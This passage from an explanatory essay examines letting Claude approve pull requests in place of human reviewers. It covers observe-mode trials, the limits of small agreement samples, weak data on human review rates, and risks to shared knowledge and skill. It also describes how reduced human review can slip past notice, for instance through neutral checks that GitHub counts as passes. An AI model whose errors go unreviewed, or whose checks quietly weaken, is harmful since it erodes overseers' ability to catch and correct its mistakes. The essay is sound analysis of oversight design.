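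At 15 minutes per review, the second policy takes 250 more hours and stops five risky PRs from merging unread, which is 50 hours per risky PR. That may be worthwhile for a bank but not for a company that makes a recipe app. The team can recover some of those hours without trusting a classifier by exempting changes that touch only the help pages, because the author's description can't alter where a file is located.

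The Claude Code team lets its classifier exempt PRs from human approval. It limits the risk with a fixed list of files that always need human approval, and with flags and staged releases that make mistakes easier to undo. A customer who copies the classifier without the rest of the process takes a bigger risk than Anthropic does.

### Trying a policy in observe mode

Anthropic advises teams to start Claude Approvals in observe mode by setting `mode: observe` in the policy. The check then shows what the policy would decide, but Claude approves nothing. Once the decisions match those of the team's own reviewers, the team can switch to `enforce` and require the check.

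A short trial can't show that Claude's mistakes are rare. If Claude would have approved 100 PRs and the human reviewers also approved all 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3%. Over 2,000 PRs, that would be 60 changes a person would have sent back. Matching the reviewers is also a weak test if they skim, since they may have approved the same bugs Claude would. The team can learn more by looking at PRs that later caused problems and checking which ones its policy would have let through.

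Even in observe mode, adding a policy file can stop automatic code reviews, as ryanvale (2026) explains in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*. If the policy covers every file that a PR changes, Code Review usually no longer starts by itself unless a matching rule mentions it, as the `advisory` lines do. The check normally ends as neutral in observe mode, which GitHub treats as a pass, so a team could see every PR pass and not notice that the reviews had stopped. ryanvale also warns that Anthropic may still charge for running the models during the trial.

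Anthropic gives many customers more cautious advice than its own team follows. Its course on AI in PR review calls for branch protection that requires approval from a code owner, the person the team has made responsible for the files being changed. Vatsal Bhatt, a director of engineering at the telecom company TELUS, says on the Claude Ship product page that TELUS keeps a human in the loop and focuses that person's time on the changes that need it.

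### How often does a person look?

Public data give only a rough idea of how often people look at PRs that agents have handled. *CodeReviewBench* samples merged PRs that have comments from an AI reviewer, and more than half of those PRs showed no visible action after the AI review except the merge.

This doesn't mean that people ignore half of agent-written PRs. The sample selects PRs by reviewer, not author, so it mixes agents' code with people's. It also excludes PRs that never merged. A colleague may have read the change without commenting, or approved it before the AI review arrived. Visible approvals can also overstate human review, because a person can approve a PR without reading it.

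Measuring the rate properly would require a sample of agent-written PRs and a count of those that someone other than the agent's user reviewed. The result would also depend on how the researchers sampled and averaged. Suppose one hobbyist merges 900 agent-written PRs with no reviews, and nine companies merge 100 each and review 90% of them. In a random sample of these PRs, about 45% would have been reviewed. If the researchers instead averaged the rates of the ten repositories, they would get 81%, which describes the typical project rather than the typical PR.

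Hobbyists may have no colleague to review their code. paddo says that no other person checks the code in most of paddo's own repositories. A low rate of human review in public repositories could reflect many projects like these.

### What a team loses when people stop reading code

In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) tells developers to stop reading diffs because it slows them and their agents down. Bronsdon sets the task and its limits, has agents gather evidence that the code works, and asks another model about the exceptions. A model from a different family also reviews the code. The advice does not apply to critical systems where a mistake could endanger lives.

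The Claude Code team takes a less extreme position, since people still approve its riskier changes. Both approaches mean people read less code, and critics worry about how that affects shared knowledge, responsibility and skill.

The team has said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code and that nobody needs to. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) objects that getting by without such a model most of the time is different from not needing one. claudenews takes the team's answer to be that Claude can explain any part of the code when someone needs to understand it. But if Claude both writes and explains the code, a person who hasn't read it may not notice a confident mistake. claudenews cites a case from the team's own experience in which a model gave a neat answer about closing issues (users' reports of problems) that was wrong in a way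 that mattered to those users.

Explanations on demand also help only with questions that somebody thinks to ask. When the online shop changed its delivery rule, a second copy of the old rule in the refund code caused wrong refunds. A colleague who had once reviewed the refund code might have remembered the copy. Someone relying on Claude would have had to think of asking whether the rule appeared anywhere else, which is the hard part.

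The team's rule is "You land it, you own it." Whoever lands (merges) the code is responsible for it, even if Claude wrote every line. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, reports hearing complaints from reviewers who have to take responsibility for code that their colleagues submitted without thinking. Under the team's rule, those reviewers could hand the responsibility back to their colleagues.

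GitHub is stricter in its advice to developers, telling them that being responsible for code includes understanding what it does. An engineer who lands 25 PRs in a day, roughly as many as Boris Cherny has, would need more than four hours to spend ten minutes on each. The rule makes it clear who has to deal with a fault and gives that person a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them more time to understand the code.

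As a manager, Cate also paid attention to code reviews because conflict within a team was most likely to show up there. A manager whose team no longer reviews code would have to find out about it some other way. In an experiment, Cate kept human reviewers but tried to build an automatic gate that a PR would have to pass before reaching them.

A loss of skill would be the hardest to measure because it would take years to appear. In an interview that Willison published in July 2026, a member of the Claude Code team said they often had to correct earlier models by asking whether they had checked particular files. Newer models need less correction, and the team spends the saved time deciding what to build. But making those corrections required knowing which files mattered, which people learn partly by reading and changing code. A developer who starts today and rarely reads a diff may never be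 able to make them. That may not matter much if the models keep improving, but if they still make occasional serious mistakes, the team will need people who can recognize them.

InfoQ reports that the team says there is a control it does not yet have. claudenews warns that the category of low-risk changes may gradually grow, without people noticing, as they delegate more checking to agents.

A team could guard against that by having people read a random sample of the PRs that its policy excuses from human review. Suppose it merges 400 such PRs a month and someone reads 20 of them closely. If 5% of the 400 should have had human review, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. At half an hour each, this would take ten hours a month, and the reviewers would keep some of the knowledge and practice they used to get from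 ordinary code review.
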